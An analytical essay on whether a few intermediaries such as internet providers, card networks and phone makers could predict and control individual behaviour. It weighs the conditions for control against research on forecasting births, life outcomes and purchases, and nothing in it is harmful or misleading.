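# Could a few internet providers, payment companies and device makers predict and control individual behaviour?

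## The argument and the conditions it depends on

Internet providers, payment companies and device makers are intermediaries, meaning that other people's activity passes through their networks, payment systems or devices. In most countries a handful of firms in each industry serve nearly the whole population, and few adults could get through a normal week without using all three kinds of company. Since the late 1990s, lawyers, computer scientists and political scientists have written about the power this gives the companies and any government that can give them orders. Some look mainly at the companies' records, which may reveal enough about a person to predict their behaviour. Others look at the companies' ability to refuse service. Together, these concerns form the argument that a few intermediaries could predict what each person will do and stop them from doing it.

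### One ordinary day

Marta, an invented person, works at the front desk of a dental practice. On a Tuesday she uses her phone to read the news before getting up and to buy a train ticket. She pays for lunch with a plastic card, collects a prescription on the way home, sends her sister encrypted messages and streams a film.

| Intermediary | What it sees of the day | What it could refuse |
|---|---|---|
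| Internet provider | When the household is online, how much data moves, and usually which sites and services the devices contact | A site, a service, or the whole line |
| Card network | Merchant, amount, time and card number for each purchase | A payment, a merchant, or a bank's membership of the network |
| Phone maker | Her account, the apps from its store, and her location if she has left that setting on | An app, an update, or the account itself |

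None of the three companies has a full record of Marta's day. The internet provider can link traffic to the line she shares with her partner and two children, but encryption hides the content of her messages to her sister. The card network normally learns the name of the pharmacy and the total, but not the name of the medicine. The phone maker has no record of the lunch.

The provider still learns a good deal because of how the internet works. A sender does not have to know the route to a destination, so each packet of data has to show the carriers where it is going. In *The Forgotten Preconditions for a Well-Functioning Internet*, Goodell (2021) treats this as a design flaw that helped the early network spread and later became a means of control. Before Marta's phone can open a site, it sends the site's name to a server called a resolver, which returns a numerical address, so whoever runs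 the resolver learns the name. Encrypting that request hides the name from the provider but reveals it to a large resolver company such as Google or Cloudflare. The provider can often still work out the site from the address the phone contacts next, although this is harder when thousands of sites share one address.

Goodell points to a less visible dependence on the phone's software. Operating systems and browsers come with a list of organisations that vouch for the identity of websites. Users can edit the list, but almost nobody does.

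### The premises

The argument takes Marta's kind of dependence as given and adds three premises.

1. The prediction claim: intermediaries' records make individual behaviour highly predictable.
2. The control claim: whoever directs the intermediaries can decide what individuals are able to do.
3. The link: prediction makes control cheap, because the controller has to deal with only a few people; selective, because everyone else carries on as before; and early, because the refusal can come before the act.

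Any of these can fail on its own. A company might forecast Marta's next purchase accurately but be unable to prevent it because she has cash. A government might be able to cut off anyone without being able to predict what they will do. Even if the first two premises hold, the link between them can fail. Most of what people do is routine, and routine acts such as commuting and buying groceries are the easiest to forecast, but hardly anyone wants to stop them.

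Control may not require prediction. When Marta buys her train ticket, the payment system has to approve the payment before the money moves, so a card network ordered to keep her off trains can decline the request without knowing in advance that she would travel. Intermediaries can block a site she tries to open or an app she tries to install in the same way, because they only have to recognise the act when she attempts it. A government can also order providers to disconnect everybody, which requires no knowledge of individuals but harms its own supporters and the economy as well as its opponents.

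Prediction would matter most for acts that never pass through an intermediary in a recognisable form, such as a street demonstration or a conversation with a journalist in a park. To prevent these acts by refusing a service, someone has to predict them from earlier traces, like a train ticket or a new contact, and refuse the service in time.

### Refusing at a chokepoint

The basic idea behind the control claim comes from the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig, who wrote in *Code and Other Laws of Cyberspace* (1999) that law, social norms, markets and architecture all constrain what people do. Online, the architecture is software. A car that cannot exceed the speed limit takes away a choice that a speeding law only punishes with a fine afterwards, and it needs no police. Lessig also pointed out that a government can regulate people indirectly by regulating the companies that write the code.

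Jonathan Zittrain, another legal scholar, applied this to devices in *The Future of the Internet and How to Stop It* (2008). Personal computers at the time could run any program from anyone. Zittrain expected viruses and fraud to push people towards appliances that sellers could change remotely after the sale, giving courts and governments a new means of control. In 2006, for example, a Texas judge ordered the satellite television company EchoStar to switch off the recording function of machines already in customers' homes. An appeals court suspended the order, but the company had the technical means to comply.

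In *Control point analysis*, Clark (2012) separated governments, whose laws and purchases shape the internet only indirectly, from the private companies that run it. Clark, one of the internet's early architects, then asked who can exercise direct control, what options they have, and how others can influence them. For Marta's ticket, her bank and the card network have direct control, and their main option is to decline the payment. A government can influence them through licences, sanctions law or an informal request.

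Watching a network's users and cutting them off are separate powers. Farrell and Newman (2019) distinguish them in *Weaponised interdependence*, a study of networks in which most traffic passes through a few hubs. Hubs can form without anyone planning them, because newcomers join the network that already has the most members, and a rival then has to persuade many users to move at the same time. Farrell and Newman call watching through a hub the panopticon effect, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a building in which one observer can see everybody. They call cutting others off at a hub the chokepoint effect. To use either one, a state needs authority over the hub and domestic institutions that allow it to give the order.

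Their two main cases differ in whether a government can shut others out. SWIFT, the service through which banks send each other payment instructions, carried more than 6.5 billion messages in 2016 for some 11,000 institutions. The United States and its allies can force it to hand over information and to cut off banks or whole countries. The United States can also force large internet companies to hand over information, but it lacks the institutions to make them exclude another state. So a government may be able to collect a great deal of information through a hub without being able to exclude anyone from it.

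Farrell and Newman wrote about states putting pressure on other states. Expelling a country's banks from a payment network doesn't require identifying any of their customers. Applying the same idea to individuals means identifying each of them, which is a much larger job.

### Forecasting the person

The best-known version of the prediction claim is in Shoshana Zuboff's *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019). Zuboff argues that companies such as Google collect more data about people than their services need, use the surplus to predict what those people will do, and sell the predictions, mainly to advertisers, in what Zuboff calls a market in future behaviour. Zuboff expects competition to push firms from predicting behaviour towards steering it, because the most reliable prediction is one that the seller helps to come true. Critics doubt that firms can steer people nearly that well.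 Zuboff's main examples are search and social media companies, and whether the records of internet providers or card networks allow equally good predictions is an empirical question.

The legal scholar Brett Frischmann and the philosopher Evan Selinger worry more about what happens to people than about prediction itself. Their chapter in *After the Digital Tornado*, edited by Werbach (2020), contrasts people, who are generally not fully predictable, with "simple machines", which follow a program and are. If people in some setting consistently behave like simple machines, Frischmann and Selinger want us to examine the setting. They fear an outcome they call engineered determinism, and one of the freedoms they set against it is the freedom to be off, meaning not always connected.

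A forecast can become more accurate because the model improved or because the people it covers have fewer options than before. Frischmann and Selinger argue from philosophy and thought experiments and offer no measurements, so it remains unclear how far people's options have narrowed.

A more recent and blunter statement is an opinion piece, *How AI Reverses the Political Logic of the Internet* (Komaitis, 2026). In it, Konstantinos Komaitis, an internet policy specialist, writes that AI "requires users who can be predicted and managed", and gives TikTok's feed as an example because it delivers videos the viewer never picked. But a feed that holds people's attention is weak evidence that anyone can forecast what those people will do once they put the phone down.

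### Total control as a catastrophic risk

In the gravest version of the argument, control covers everyone and never ends. The economist Bryan Caplan estimated the probability of something close to this in a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Cirkovic, 2008). He gave a 5% chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge within the next thousand years and last for a thousand or more, but admitted that the estimate involved a good deal of guesswork.

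The argument depends on succession. Stalin and Mao ruled until they died, and their successors loosened the system, partly because high officials could see that people in freer countries lived better. Without freer countries, that pressure would disappear. Caplan's estimate therefore drops to 0.1% if the number of independent countries does not fall, and rises to 25% if it falls to one.

Surveillance plays a small part in Caplan's argument. Caplan thinks better surveillance would make dissent easier to root out but would probably not make a regime last longer. After Stalin, the Soviet Union kept its population in fear by jailing a few thousand dissidents a year. A reformer at the top brought it down, and Caplan doubts that more surveillance would expose sceptics who keep quiet inside the ruling party. If the prediction claim held for private beliefs, officials could detect doubt from people's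 records and keep the next Gorbachev out of office. Caplan looked to brain scans and genetic tests for that kind of screening.

The main objection, which Caplan attributes to the writer Peter Huber, is that technology has helped people resist control. Fax machines and photocopiers helped people behind the Iron Curtain learn about the outside world and organise. Caplan's reply, that the effect of future technology is hard to predict, is rather weak. A better reply is that an office photocopier in 1985 sent no record of its copies to the manufacturer, whereas a phone today regularly connects to the servers of the company that made its software.

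In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom, by contrast, considers total surveillance as a possible remedy. He imagines an invention that would let almost anyone destroy a city. Some people would use it whatever the punishment, so a state could protect itself only by stopping nearly every attempt in advance. In Bostrom's "High-tech Panopticon", everybody wears a tag with cameras and microphones around the neck. Software classifies what the wearer is doing, and when something looks suspicious an officer reviews the images and can send the police. If the cost fell to about $140 per person per year, Bostrom estimates, the whole world could have the system for less than 1% of global output. The authorities would not need to break encryption, since they could watch the screen and keyboard directly. The maker of a phone's operating system is already in a similar position,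 because that software handles what the user types and sees.

Bostrom's tag mostly recognises acts in progress, like the card network that waits for Marta's request, and needs little forecasting.

Bostrom concedes the obvious objection that a government could turn such a system on its own population, and uses the phrase "turnkey totalitarianism" for a system that is built and kept on standby. One safeguard would be to require permission from several independent parties before the system operates, but Bostrom leaves open how likely that is to work in practice. Bostrom gives no overall verdict, and told the Oxford student newspaper Cherwell that the paper "doesn't exactly argue for mass surveillance". Brewer (2022), in *On the vulnerable world hypothesis*, weighed the costs and benefits of worldwide real-time surveillance and opposed it as things stand. The other half of Bostrom's remedy is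 stronger global governance. Eleven years before Bostrom's paper, Caplan had warned that uniting the world against a threat might prove more dangerous than the threat.

### Six conditions for the control claim

The control claim holds across a whole population only if six conditions are met together. The same six conditions apply to Russia's filtering equipment, a frozen bank account in Canada and an unapproved app on an Android phone.

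1. Coverage: does nearly everyone's activity of the relevant kind pass through the intermediaries?
2. Identification: can the intermediary tell which person is behind a connection, a payment or a device?
3. Joined records: can someone put together what different intermediaries know about the same person?
4. Selective refusal: can the intermediary stop one person or one act and leave the rest running?
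5. No usable alternative: does an ordinary person who meets a refusal have no other way, at a bearable cost, to do the same thing?
6. Common direction: can one authority make all the relevant intermediaries follow the same instruction?

Cruder forms of control require fewer of these conditions. A government that wants to disconnect a whole country needs only coverage, common direction and a lack of alternatives. Preventing Marta, and no one else, from doing something by any route requires all six.

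Records often identify people less reliably than they seem to. A whole family may share one home internet line, and a gift card bought with cash isn't linked to a name. Combining records can partly solve this, because a phone that is at the practice every weekday and in the same flat every night probably belongs to one particular receptionist.

Encryption mostly affects selective refusal. In *Internet Consolidation*, a work in progress for the engineers who write internet standards, Nottingham (2022) explains that a network can still block traffic it cannot read but finds it harder to single out a target. When a large company mixes many users' traffic, a censor who wants to block one user may have to block them all, and some services become too big to block. But this protection requires a few large companies to carry much of the traffic, which makes coverage more complete.

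Nottingham also sensibly suggests judging alternatives by how much time, money, skill and coordination switching would take, and how much function would be lost. A workaround that a programmer can set up in ten minutes is no alternative for Marta if she cannot set it up.

Private companies are less likely to meet the condition of common direction by themselves than any of the others, because they compete with each other and answer to different governments. Law can impose common direction. Palfrey and Rogoyski (2006) described states turning to private parties in the middle of the network to control what passes through it. Law can also hinder it. European privacy rules, for example, limit what internet providers may collect and store, and therefore what a government can demand from them. Bostrom's scheme of several independent permissions is meant to prevent common direction.

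### How to judge a prediction

Accuracy figures are easy to misread unless the reader knows the terms base rate, precision and recall. In an invented example, a phone company wants to predict which of its 1,000 subscribers in a town will travel to another city tomorrow. Fifty of them will, so the base rate, meaning how common the thing is in the population, is 5%. The company's model flags 80 people, and 30 of them travel. Precision is the share of flagged people who travel, here 30 out of 80, or 37.5%. Recall is the share of travellers whom the model flagged, here 30 out of 50, or 60%.

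The model also gets 900 of the people who stay at home right, so it is correct about 930 people out of 1,000, or 93%. But a forecast that nobody will travel is correct about 950 people, or 95%. A simple forecast of this kind is called a baseline, and a complex model has to beat it to show that it adds anything.

This model is less accurate overall than simply predicting that nobody will travel, but it is still informative, because a flagged subscriber is seven and a half times as likely to travel as one picked at random. Whether that is good enough depends on how the company uses the predictions. If it sends all 80 people a hotel advertisement, the 50 who stay at home lose a few seconds. If it blocks all 80 people's bank cards to keep the travellers in town, it punishes 50 people who would have stayed anyway and misses 20 who leave. Precision usually falls further as the base rate falls,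 and the acts that police most want to foresee are far rarer than a trip to the next city.

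## Predicting births and other life events

Social scientists have tested the prediction claim most thoroughly on major life events, such as births, early deaths, evictions and school results. These forecasts are easy to check because a register or a later survey shows what happened. The data come from governments and long-running surveys, and they cover some subjects more fully than any company's files. A population register would list Marta's partner, children and every address she has had, and a tax record would give her income.

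### Two early results that disagreed

In 2017, 160 teams of researchers competed in the Fragile Families Challenge to predict six outcomes for American 15-year-olds and their families, including the child's grades, eviction from the family home and the loss of a parent's job. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) reports the results. The teams had 12,942 variables about 4,242 families, which interviewers had gathered between the child's birth and age nine. They could train their models on the outcomes for half of the families, and the organisers kept back the other half for scoring.

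The measure was R², which compares a model with somebody who guesses the average for everyone:

R² = 1 − (sum of the model's squared errors) ÷ (sum of the squared errors from guessing the average)

Suppose three pupils have grades of 2, 3 and 4, and the average in earlier data was 3. Guessing 3 for each pupil gives squared errors of 1, 0 and 1, a total of 2. A model that forecasts 2.5, 3 and 3.5 has squared errors that total 0.5, so its R² is 1 − 0.5/2, or 0.75. A perfect model scores 1, a model that does only as well as guessing the average scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0.

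The best entries reached an R² of about 0.2 for grades and for material hardship, which covers things like hunger and unpaid bills. The best R² for the other four outcomes was about 0.05. A simple model using four variables chosen by an expert did only slightly worse than the winners and better than many entries. Three of its variables described the mother at the time of the birth (race or ethnicity, marital status and education), and the fourth was the outcome itself, or something close to it, measured when the child was nine. Although the teams used very different methods, their forecasts were closer to each other than to the actual outcomes.

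In *Using Sequences of Life-events to Predict Human Lives* (2023), Savcisens, Eliassi-Rad and colleagues argued that more detailed data leads to a different conclusion. They had day-by-day records on the roughly 6 million residents of Denmark from 2008 to 2015, covering health, education, jobs, income, addresses and working hours. They wrote out each life as a sequence of events in an artificial language and trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind today's chatbots, on these sequences. They then used the model, life2vec, to predict which people aged 30 to 55 would die in the four years from January 2016.

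It scored 0.41 on a version of the Matthews correlation coefficient, where guesswork scores 0 and a perfect forecast scores 1. That was 11% better than the simpler methods tested against it. The researchers concluded that "accurate individual predictions are indeed possible", which overstates what a score of 0.41 shows. The Danish and American tests also differed in country, age group, outcome and number of people, so we can't tell how much of the difference in results came from the richer records.

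### The Dutch births contest

*Births are difficult to predict* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) describes a fairer test, in which dozens of teams applied different methods to the same records. The teams tried to predict which Dutch residents aged 18 to 45 would have a new child, by birth or adoption, between 2021 and 2023, using only data from 2020 and earlier. The contest ran in 2024, and the results came out in September 2026.

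In the main phase, 147 researchers in 41 teams worked with data from a national survey panel. The data had more than 30,000 variables, including health, values, personality and plans for children, but the outcome was known for only 1,382 people. The organisers scored the entries on 395 of those people.

Twelve teams then got access to official records on the whole age group, about 6 million people. The records covered family, income, wealth, education, jobs and addresses, often back to the mid-1990s, and identified each person's relatives, neighbours, colleagues and classmates. The teams trained their models on data from about 4 million people, and the organisers scored the forecasts on more than a million others. The data excluded medical treatment, prescriptions and healthcare costs because these were too sensitive.

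The contest used the F1 score, which combines precision and recall into one number:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

F1 is low if either precision or recall is low, so a model gains little by flagging everybody or only a few obvious cases. The imaginary phone company that predicted trips with 37.5% precision and 60% recall would score 0.46. F1 ignores people whom a model correctly leaves unflagged. In the Dutch registers, 85% of people had no new child, so a model that predicted no births would be right for 85% of people but score 0.

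| Forecast | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registers, basic demographics only | 0.49 | 0.12 | 0.19 |
| Registers, best model | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| Survey, basic demographics only | 0.39 | 0.18 | 0.25 |
| Survey, stated intentions only | 0.76 | 0.55 | 0.64 |
| Survey, best model | 0.91 | 0.66 | 0.76 |
| Simulated ceiling for the survey, 17% of births from failed contraception | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
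| Simulated ceiling for the survey, 1% of births from failed contraception | 0.91 | 0.98 | 0.94 |

Out of every 1,000 people in the registers, about 150 had a child. The best register model flagged roughly 175 people, of whom 96 had a child and 79 did not. It missed another 54 who did. A flagged person was three to four times as likely to have a child as someone picked at random. Predictions this accurate are useful for planning nursery places, but they would be a poor basis for treating any one person differently.

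The survey model predicted births better than the register model, using data on a tiny fraction as many people. Part of its lead is an artefact, because F1 tends to rise with the base rate and 22% of the people in the survey sample had a child. Sivak and colleagues corrected for this in two ways, which gave the survey model an F1 of 0.63 or 0.68, much closer to the register model's 0.59. But the survey model also made smaller errors when both models made predictions for the same people.

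Most of the survey's advantage came from asking people what they wanted. A forecast using one variable, built from two questions about whether and when people hoped to have a child, scored 0.64, and only 38% of the survey models beat it. When Sivak and colleagues removed all the questions about intentions from the winning model, its score fell from 0.76 to 0.65. A stated wish not to have children was especially informative. Of 337 partnered women who did not expect another child, 12 had one within three years. Hopes of having a child were less reliable, and people who hoped for one within one or two years were much more likely to have one in time than those who hoped for one within three.

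Sivak and colleagues retrained a version of the survey model to test combining the two sources. Adding the register model's forecasts raised its F1 modestly, from 0.63 to 0.68. Anyone who can join records across organisations should expect some similar gain, though here it came on top of answers that people had given voluntarily.

### Why bigger models and more people added little

The winning models in both phases were ensembles of decision trees. A decision tree sorts people by asking simple questions, such as whether they are under 35 and whether they have a partner. An ensemble adds up the predictions of many trees, each correcting the errors of the ones before it. The newer methods entered in the register phase did not beat this established one. A transformer in the style of life2vec, trained from scratch on about 19 million life sequences, scored 0.57 against the winner's 0.59.

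A language model also scored 0.57. The researchers turned each person's records into a biography of about three pages and fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, an openly available model, on these texts. Each biography included a phrase giving a decision-tree model's forecast, and the researchers report that this phrase accounted for most of the score.

The contest does not rule out that a larger language model would do better, because both teams had little computing power and a 2024 model of that size is small by present standards. In *LifeSentence*, Liu, Xi and colleagues (2026) have since fine-tuned a model three times as large on life histories from survey panels. They reason that knowledge from general training can make up for the small number of people in a survey.

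The Dutch records probably limited the predictions more than the models did. The five best register models all missed the same 21% of the people who had a child, and averaging the models or pooling their variables did not improve the score. If the problem were one method, another would probably have caught more of those people.

Training on more people did not help much either. Sivak and colleagues retrained the best register model on samples of increasing size. It scored 0.50 with about as many people as the survey had and 0.59 with all 4 million, but the gains were marginal beyond roughly 100,000 people. A sample of that size includes many 31-year-olds with a partner and one toddler, so the model can already estimate well how many of them have another child. Adding a million people makes that estimate slightly more exact, but it doesn't help the model distinguish between two women with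 identical records, one of whom has decided to stop at one child. Very large samples still had some value for rarer patterns, since combining the registers with the survey improved predictions only when the register model had trained on the full population.

### How much of a birth is luck

No model could have scored 1, because conception is partly a matter of chance. Sivak and colleagues estimated how much with a simulation.

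They built an artificial population by drawing repeatedly from 1,231 real women in the survey, keeping only each woman's age, whether she had a partner and whether she wanted a child within three years. In the simulation, everyone who had a partner and wanted a child began trying immediately. Whether they conceived in a given month was random, with odds that differed between individuals and fell with age, and some pregnancies ended in loss. Nobody else had a child except some people picked at random to represent failed contraception. They then fitted a model using all three facts about each artificial person. Since only those facts and luck had decided the outcomes, the model's errors were due to luck.

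How accurately births can be predicted depends on how many result from failed contraception, which is hard to measure. If 1% do, the highest possible F1 score is 0.94 for the survey and 0.96 for the registers. About 17% of Dutch births are unplanned, and if all of them resulted from random contraceptive failures, the highest possible scores would fall to 0.86 and 0.88.

So the best models, at 0.76 and 0.59, were well short of the ceiling set by luck in conception and pregnancy. The table shows that nearly all of the survey model's gap is in recall. Its precision already matches the ceiling, since 91% of the births it predicted happened, but it missed a third of the births. To reach the ceiling, it would have to find between 83% and 99% of all births. Over all the rounds of the contest, the teams with high-precision models raised recall from 58% to 66%.

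Some of those missed births might be predictable from information the teams lacked, such as health records, genetic data or what people say to their friends. Others probably depend on accidents outside the simulation, like meeting a partner or losing a job. The ceiling assumes perfect knowledge of what each person wants, which the registers lacked. It is also likely to be too high, because the simulated people never change their minds or put off trying for a baby. But some of what the simulation treats as luck may come from genes or environment that somebody could in principle measure. Sivak and colleagues accept this but expect that most of it can't be measured in practice, since that would take data on individual cycles and cells.

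### Hundreds of outcomes at once

Births might be unusually hard or easy to predict. In *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds*, Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) used the families from the 2017 contest to forecast 484 outcomes when the children were 15, from suspensions to how many nights a week the family ate dinner together. For each outcome, they trained up to 15,160 models on data from birth to age nine, then tested the best one on families whose data had not been used to choose it.

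The median R² was 0.03, so for a typical outcome the model's squared errors were 3% smaller than those from guessing the average for every family. For 31% of the outcomes, the winning model did no better than guessing the average. Cantrell and colleagues also compared each winner with a baseline that used only the variable most closely related to the outcome. The median gain in R² over this baseline was 0.01. Even among the most predictable tenth of outcomes, where the median R² was 0.35, the gain was 0.06.

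A few outcomes were far more predictable. The scores were 0.63 for whether the child's main carer was married to the other biological parent, 0.62 for the child's height and 0.53 for household income. All three change slowly or grow along a fairly steady path. For height, a model using only the child's sex scored 0.33, and adding the child's height percentile at age nine raised the score to 0.62, level with the winner.

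Births look fairly predictable compared with the other outcomes. The best Dutch models had an R² of 0.53 on the survey and 0.35 on the registers. The low figure for other outcomes comes partly from choosing teenagers, since parents' outcomes were generally easier to forecast than their children's, with a median R² of 0.11 against 0.02. That study also included a high share of poor families, whose lives may be less settled. Its forecasts were for six years ahead, whereas social service agencies often need forecasts for only a few weeks or months ahead. Cantrell and colleagues expect accuracy to fall the further ahead a forecast is made, but nobody has established how fast.

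### The dispute over limits

To explain why the errors are so large, Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2023), in *The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks*, split the expected squared error of any forecast into two parts.

Expected squared error = irreducible error + learning error

A model cannot distinguish Marta from people whose records are identical to hers, so it must make the same forecast for all of them. The best forecast is the group's average outcome. Irreducible error is the spread of real outcomes around that average, and learning error is the distance between the group's true average and the model's estimate of it.

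Training on more people reduces the learning error but not the irreducible error, which fits the flattening curve in the Dutch registers. Adding variables reduces the irreducible error by splitting people who look alike in the data into smaller groups, but it also makes each group's average harder to learn. With 12,942 yes-or-no variables, there would be more possible combinations than atoms in the universe.

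Lundberg and colleagues interviewed 40 families from the American survey to find out what the records had missed, deliberately including children whose grades the best model had got badly wrong. The model predicted that Charles (a pseudonym) would have a grade average of 3.15 on a scale from 1 to 4, but he reported 1.75. He was at an online school, and that term he had moved his schoolwork from the dining room, where his parents could see him, to the basement, where he played video games. His mother put a stop to it, and his grades recovered.

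Hennessey's predicted grade point average was 2.71, but she reported 1.25. At nine she had said she was "not very close" to her mother, the lowest answer on the form, but the interview revealed physical fights and calls to the police. Lola did better than predicted, helped by a neighbour and grandparents who did not appear in the data. Lundberg and colleagues found no short list of missing questions that would have corrected many predictions at once.

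Better records would help a company or government more in some of these three cases than in others. A phone might well have revealed Charles's gaming while it was going on, and Lola's grandparents would show up in calls and locations. No record from before he was nine could have included the basement. To foresee events like that, a company or government would have to keep watching and revising its forecast.

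Yan and Rahal (2024), in *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction*, object to calling prediction error "irreducible". They separate error that comes from ignorance, such as badly measured variables or a poor model, from true randomness. An outcome that is unpredictable from today's variables may become predictable once somebody measures the right thing. For example, scientists only recently became able to measure epigenetic data, which describe chemical changes that affect how genes work. Yan and Rahal conclude that no one can know the limit of prediction, because no one can know when all the error from ignorance has been removed. They argue that researchers should speak only of how predictable something is with current data and technology.

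The disagreement is partly about words. Lundberg and colleagues define irreducible error relative to a given task and acknowledge that changing the task, for example by adding variables, changes the error. But they expect low accuracy to be normal for forecasts from surveys, while Yan and Rahal think some life trajectories may one day be trivial to predict. The Dutch simulation quantifies part of the limit. Yan and Rahal are among the paper's many co-authors, and its careful wording about what might still prove predictable is close to their position.

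In *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2026), the philosophers of science Freiesleben and Zezulka argue that a low score shows an outcome is unpredictable only under certain conditions. The models must be varied, there must be enough data for the best entry to come close to the best possible forecast, and no important variables can be missing. The 2017 contest had variety, with 160 teams, but it had three times as many variables as families, and the interviews revealed gaps in the data. They therefore conclude only that, with the data normally available, forecasts of individual lives beat chance but are very likely to remain poor on average, especially for young and marginalised people. They also mention exceptions, such as an R² of 0.53 for the hourly wages of people in their forties.

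That reading of the evidence seems right to me, and the births contest strengthens it because the number of people was no longer the problem there.

### The records these studies did not use

None of these researchers had the minute-by-minute records that intermediaries hold. The Dutch register includes the date of a change of address, and the Danish data include the date of a hospital visit, but neither includes searches, messages, card payments or phone locations. The low scores are therefore evidence about predictions from surveys and government files, and they don't show how well a phone maker could predict the same events.

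Company records might narrow the gap in the births forecast, since the most valuable variable was what people wanted. Someone who installs a fertility app or starts buying folic acid reveals something close to an intention without answering a survey. But Lundberg and colleagues warn that data gathered for business or administration, however plentiful, may be less useful for prediction than answers to questions that researchers designed for the purpose. The Dutch results support this warning, because forecasts trained on register data for 4 million people scored lower than forecasts from a panel of 1,382.

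Lundberg and colleagues say their pessimism about prediction might not apply to forecasts that look only a day or so ahead, or to those where the last value is a good guide to the next. Much of what card and location records could predict fits both descriptions.

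## Predicting the next purchase and the next place

A card network can check a forecast much sooner than the organisers of the births contest could. If it predicts where Marta will shop next, it usually learns within a day or two whether it was right, and it can repeat the test billions of times. A phone company can do the same with her movements. The prediction claim should therefore be most likely to hold for purchases and movements.

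### How Visa's model works

Visa processes more than 300 billion transactions a year for over 150 million merchants. Yeh, Saini and colleagues (2025) describe in *TREASURE* a model they built at Visa to learn from these transactions. They sampled about six billion transactions that 30 million cardholders made between September 2020 and November 2022, trained the model on the first 24 months and tested it on the last month. The model works in four steps.

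1. Grouping. Visa's log lists purchases in the order they arrive, so one card's purchases lie scattered among everyone else's. The researchers gather each card's purchases and sort them by time. Five details stay the same for a given card, such as the bank that issued it, and sixteen change with each purchase, such as the merchant and the amount.
2. Encoding. The model turns each purchase into a list of numbers. Every merchant and country has its own list, which training adjusts until similar places have similar numbers. Drugstores ended up close to grocery stores, although nobody told the model that the two are alike.
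3. Predicting the next purchase. A transformer reads up to 512 past purchases, which covers more than two years for most people, and estimates all sixteen changing details of the next one. The merchant is the hardest, with over 100 million possible answers. Comparing them all would take too much memory, so in training the model compares the right merchant with about a thousand random ones.
4. Judging the present purchase. From the same history, the model estimates how the payment network will respond to the purchase under way, and whether the purchase falls outside the cardholder's normal behaviour. The researchers treat this abnormal-behaviour flag as the most important output and set up the training so that it counts most.

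In the test month, the model's top guess for the next merchant was right 14% of the time. It got the merchant's city right 19% of the time, the category (such as restaurants) 43% and the country 56%. The model was also 111% better at detecting abnormal behaviour than the system Visa was using.

That last figure is hard to interpret because Yeh and colleagues do not disclose what it measures. If it were the share of fraud caught, an improvement of 111% could mean a rise from 10% to 21% or from 40% to 84%. They also do not name the 21 details or say how many honest purchases the model would flag. Visa had not yet fully deployed the model when they wrote.

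### The "same as usual" guess

Yeh and colleagues compared their model with other neural networks but not with the obvious baseline of guessing that people will go where they usually go. An older study, *The predictability of consumer visitation patterns* (Krumme, Llorente and colleagues, 2013), gives an idea of how well that guess might do. It used card records from two banks, one North American and one European. The average customer made 13% of purchases at their favourite shop in the North American data and 22% in the European data, so always guessing the favourite shop would be right about that often.

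Krumme and colleagues then tried a Markov model, which forecasts the next shop from the current one. Trained on one person's purchases, it did worse than the simple guess unless it had at least three months of data. Trained on everybody's purchases together, it reached 25% to 27%, slightly better than the simple guess. The order of purchases carried little information. Someone who goes to the supermarket and the post office every week may visit them in either order, and shoppers kept finding new routes between familiar places.

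So Visa's 14% is close to the accuracy of habit-based guesses on the North American cards. The comparison is loose, because Krumme and colleagues kept only customers who made 50 to 120 purchases a month, whereas Visa's sample averages about eight. People who use a card rarely may be harder to predict, and a transformer may improve predictions for them a good deal, but nobody outside Visa can tell without a habit-based baseline for Visa's sample.

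The 56% figure for the country is surprisingly low. Most people buy most things in the country where they live, so guessing the same country as last time should be right more often than that. Online shops registered abroad might explain part of the gap, but Yeh and colleagues do not discuss it.

### Which tasks improve with scale

Visa has a second model of this kind, *TransactionGPT* (2025), also trained on billions of transactions. Banks have a wider view of their customers than a card network does. *PRAGMA* (Ostroukhov, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2026) describes a model of customers of Revolut, an app-based bank, that learned from 24 billion events in the histories of 26 million users in 111 countries. Besides card payments and transfers, the events include which screens people opened in the app, what they traded and which messages the bank sent them.

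The researchers hid parts of each history and trained the model to fill them in. They then adapted it to six practical tasks and compared it with the specialised model for each. They built versions with 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) to see whether larger models did better.

| Task | Measure | 10 million | 100 million | 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
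| Will this borrower default within 12 months? | PR-AUC | +70.3% | +98.0% | +130.2% |
| Will a customer who abandoned a loan application open a follow-up message? | PR-AUC | +76.6% | +76.7% | +79.4% |
| Which products will this customer take up? | Mean average precision | +10.6% | +31.5% | +40.5% |
| Is this payment fraudulent? | Recall | +33.4% | +66.4% | +64.7% |
| Is this payment fraudulent? | Precision | +0.3% | +12.3% | +16.7% |
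| Will this subscription payment repeat next month? | F1 | +5.2% | +5.8% | +5.6% |
| Will this customer make the bank a profit? | PR-AUC | −1.2% | +0.3% | +1.8% |

PR-AUC averages a model's precision over every level of recall. Random guessing gives a PR-AUC equal to the base rate, which is close to zero for rare events, so a model's score can double and still be low. A 130% gain on loan defaults might mean a rise from 5% to 11.5%, or from 30% to 69%. Ostroukhov and colleagues withhold the actual scores for commercial reasons.

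Credit scoring improved most with scale. Results for subscriptions hardly improved, although the largest model was a hundred times the size of the smallest. A payment that repeats every month is easy to recognise, so the older model may have left little to improve. The profit forecast also barely improved, probably because the task is so hard. The model often has only a couple of weeks of history and has to look six months or more ahead, which is more like forecasting births than guessing the next purchase.

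Ostroukhov and colleagues added account details, such as the customer's plan and how long they had held the account, to the smallest model's event histories. With these details, fraud recall rose by 86% and precision by 47%, but the subscription score rose by only 2.4%.

A much smaller model has since improved the forecasting of regular payments. *CADENCE* (Wu and Huang, 2026) describes a model with 2.7 million parameters, developed at Slope, a lender to small businesses, using 47 million bank transactions. From the past payments between a business and one customer or supplier, the model estimates the probability that the next payment will fall on each of the next 200 days, and the probability that none will come in that time. It predicted the date of the next payment to within a day 93.3% more often than Slope's existing method, but its F1 score for whether a payment would come at all was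 only 6.7% higher.

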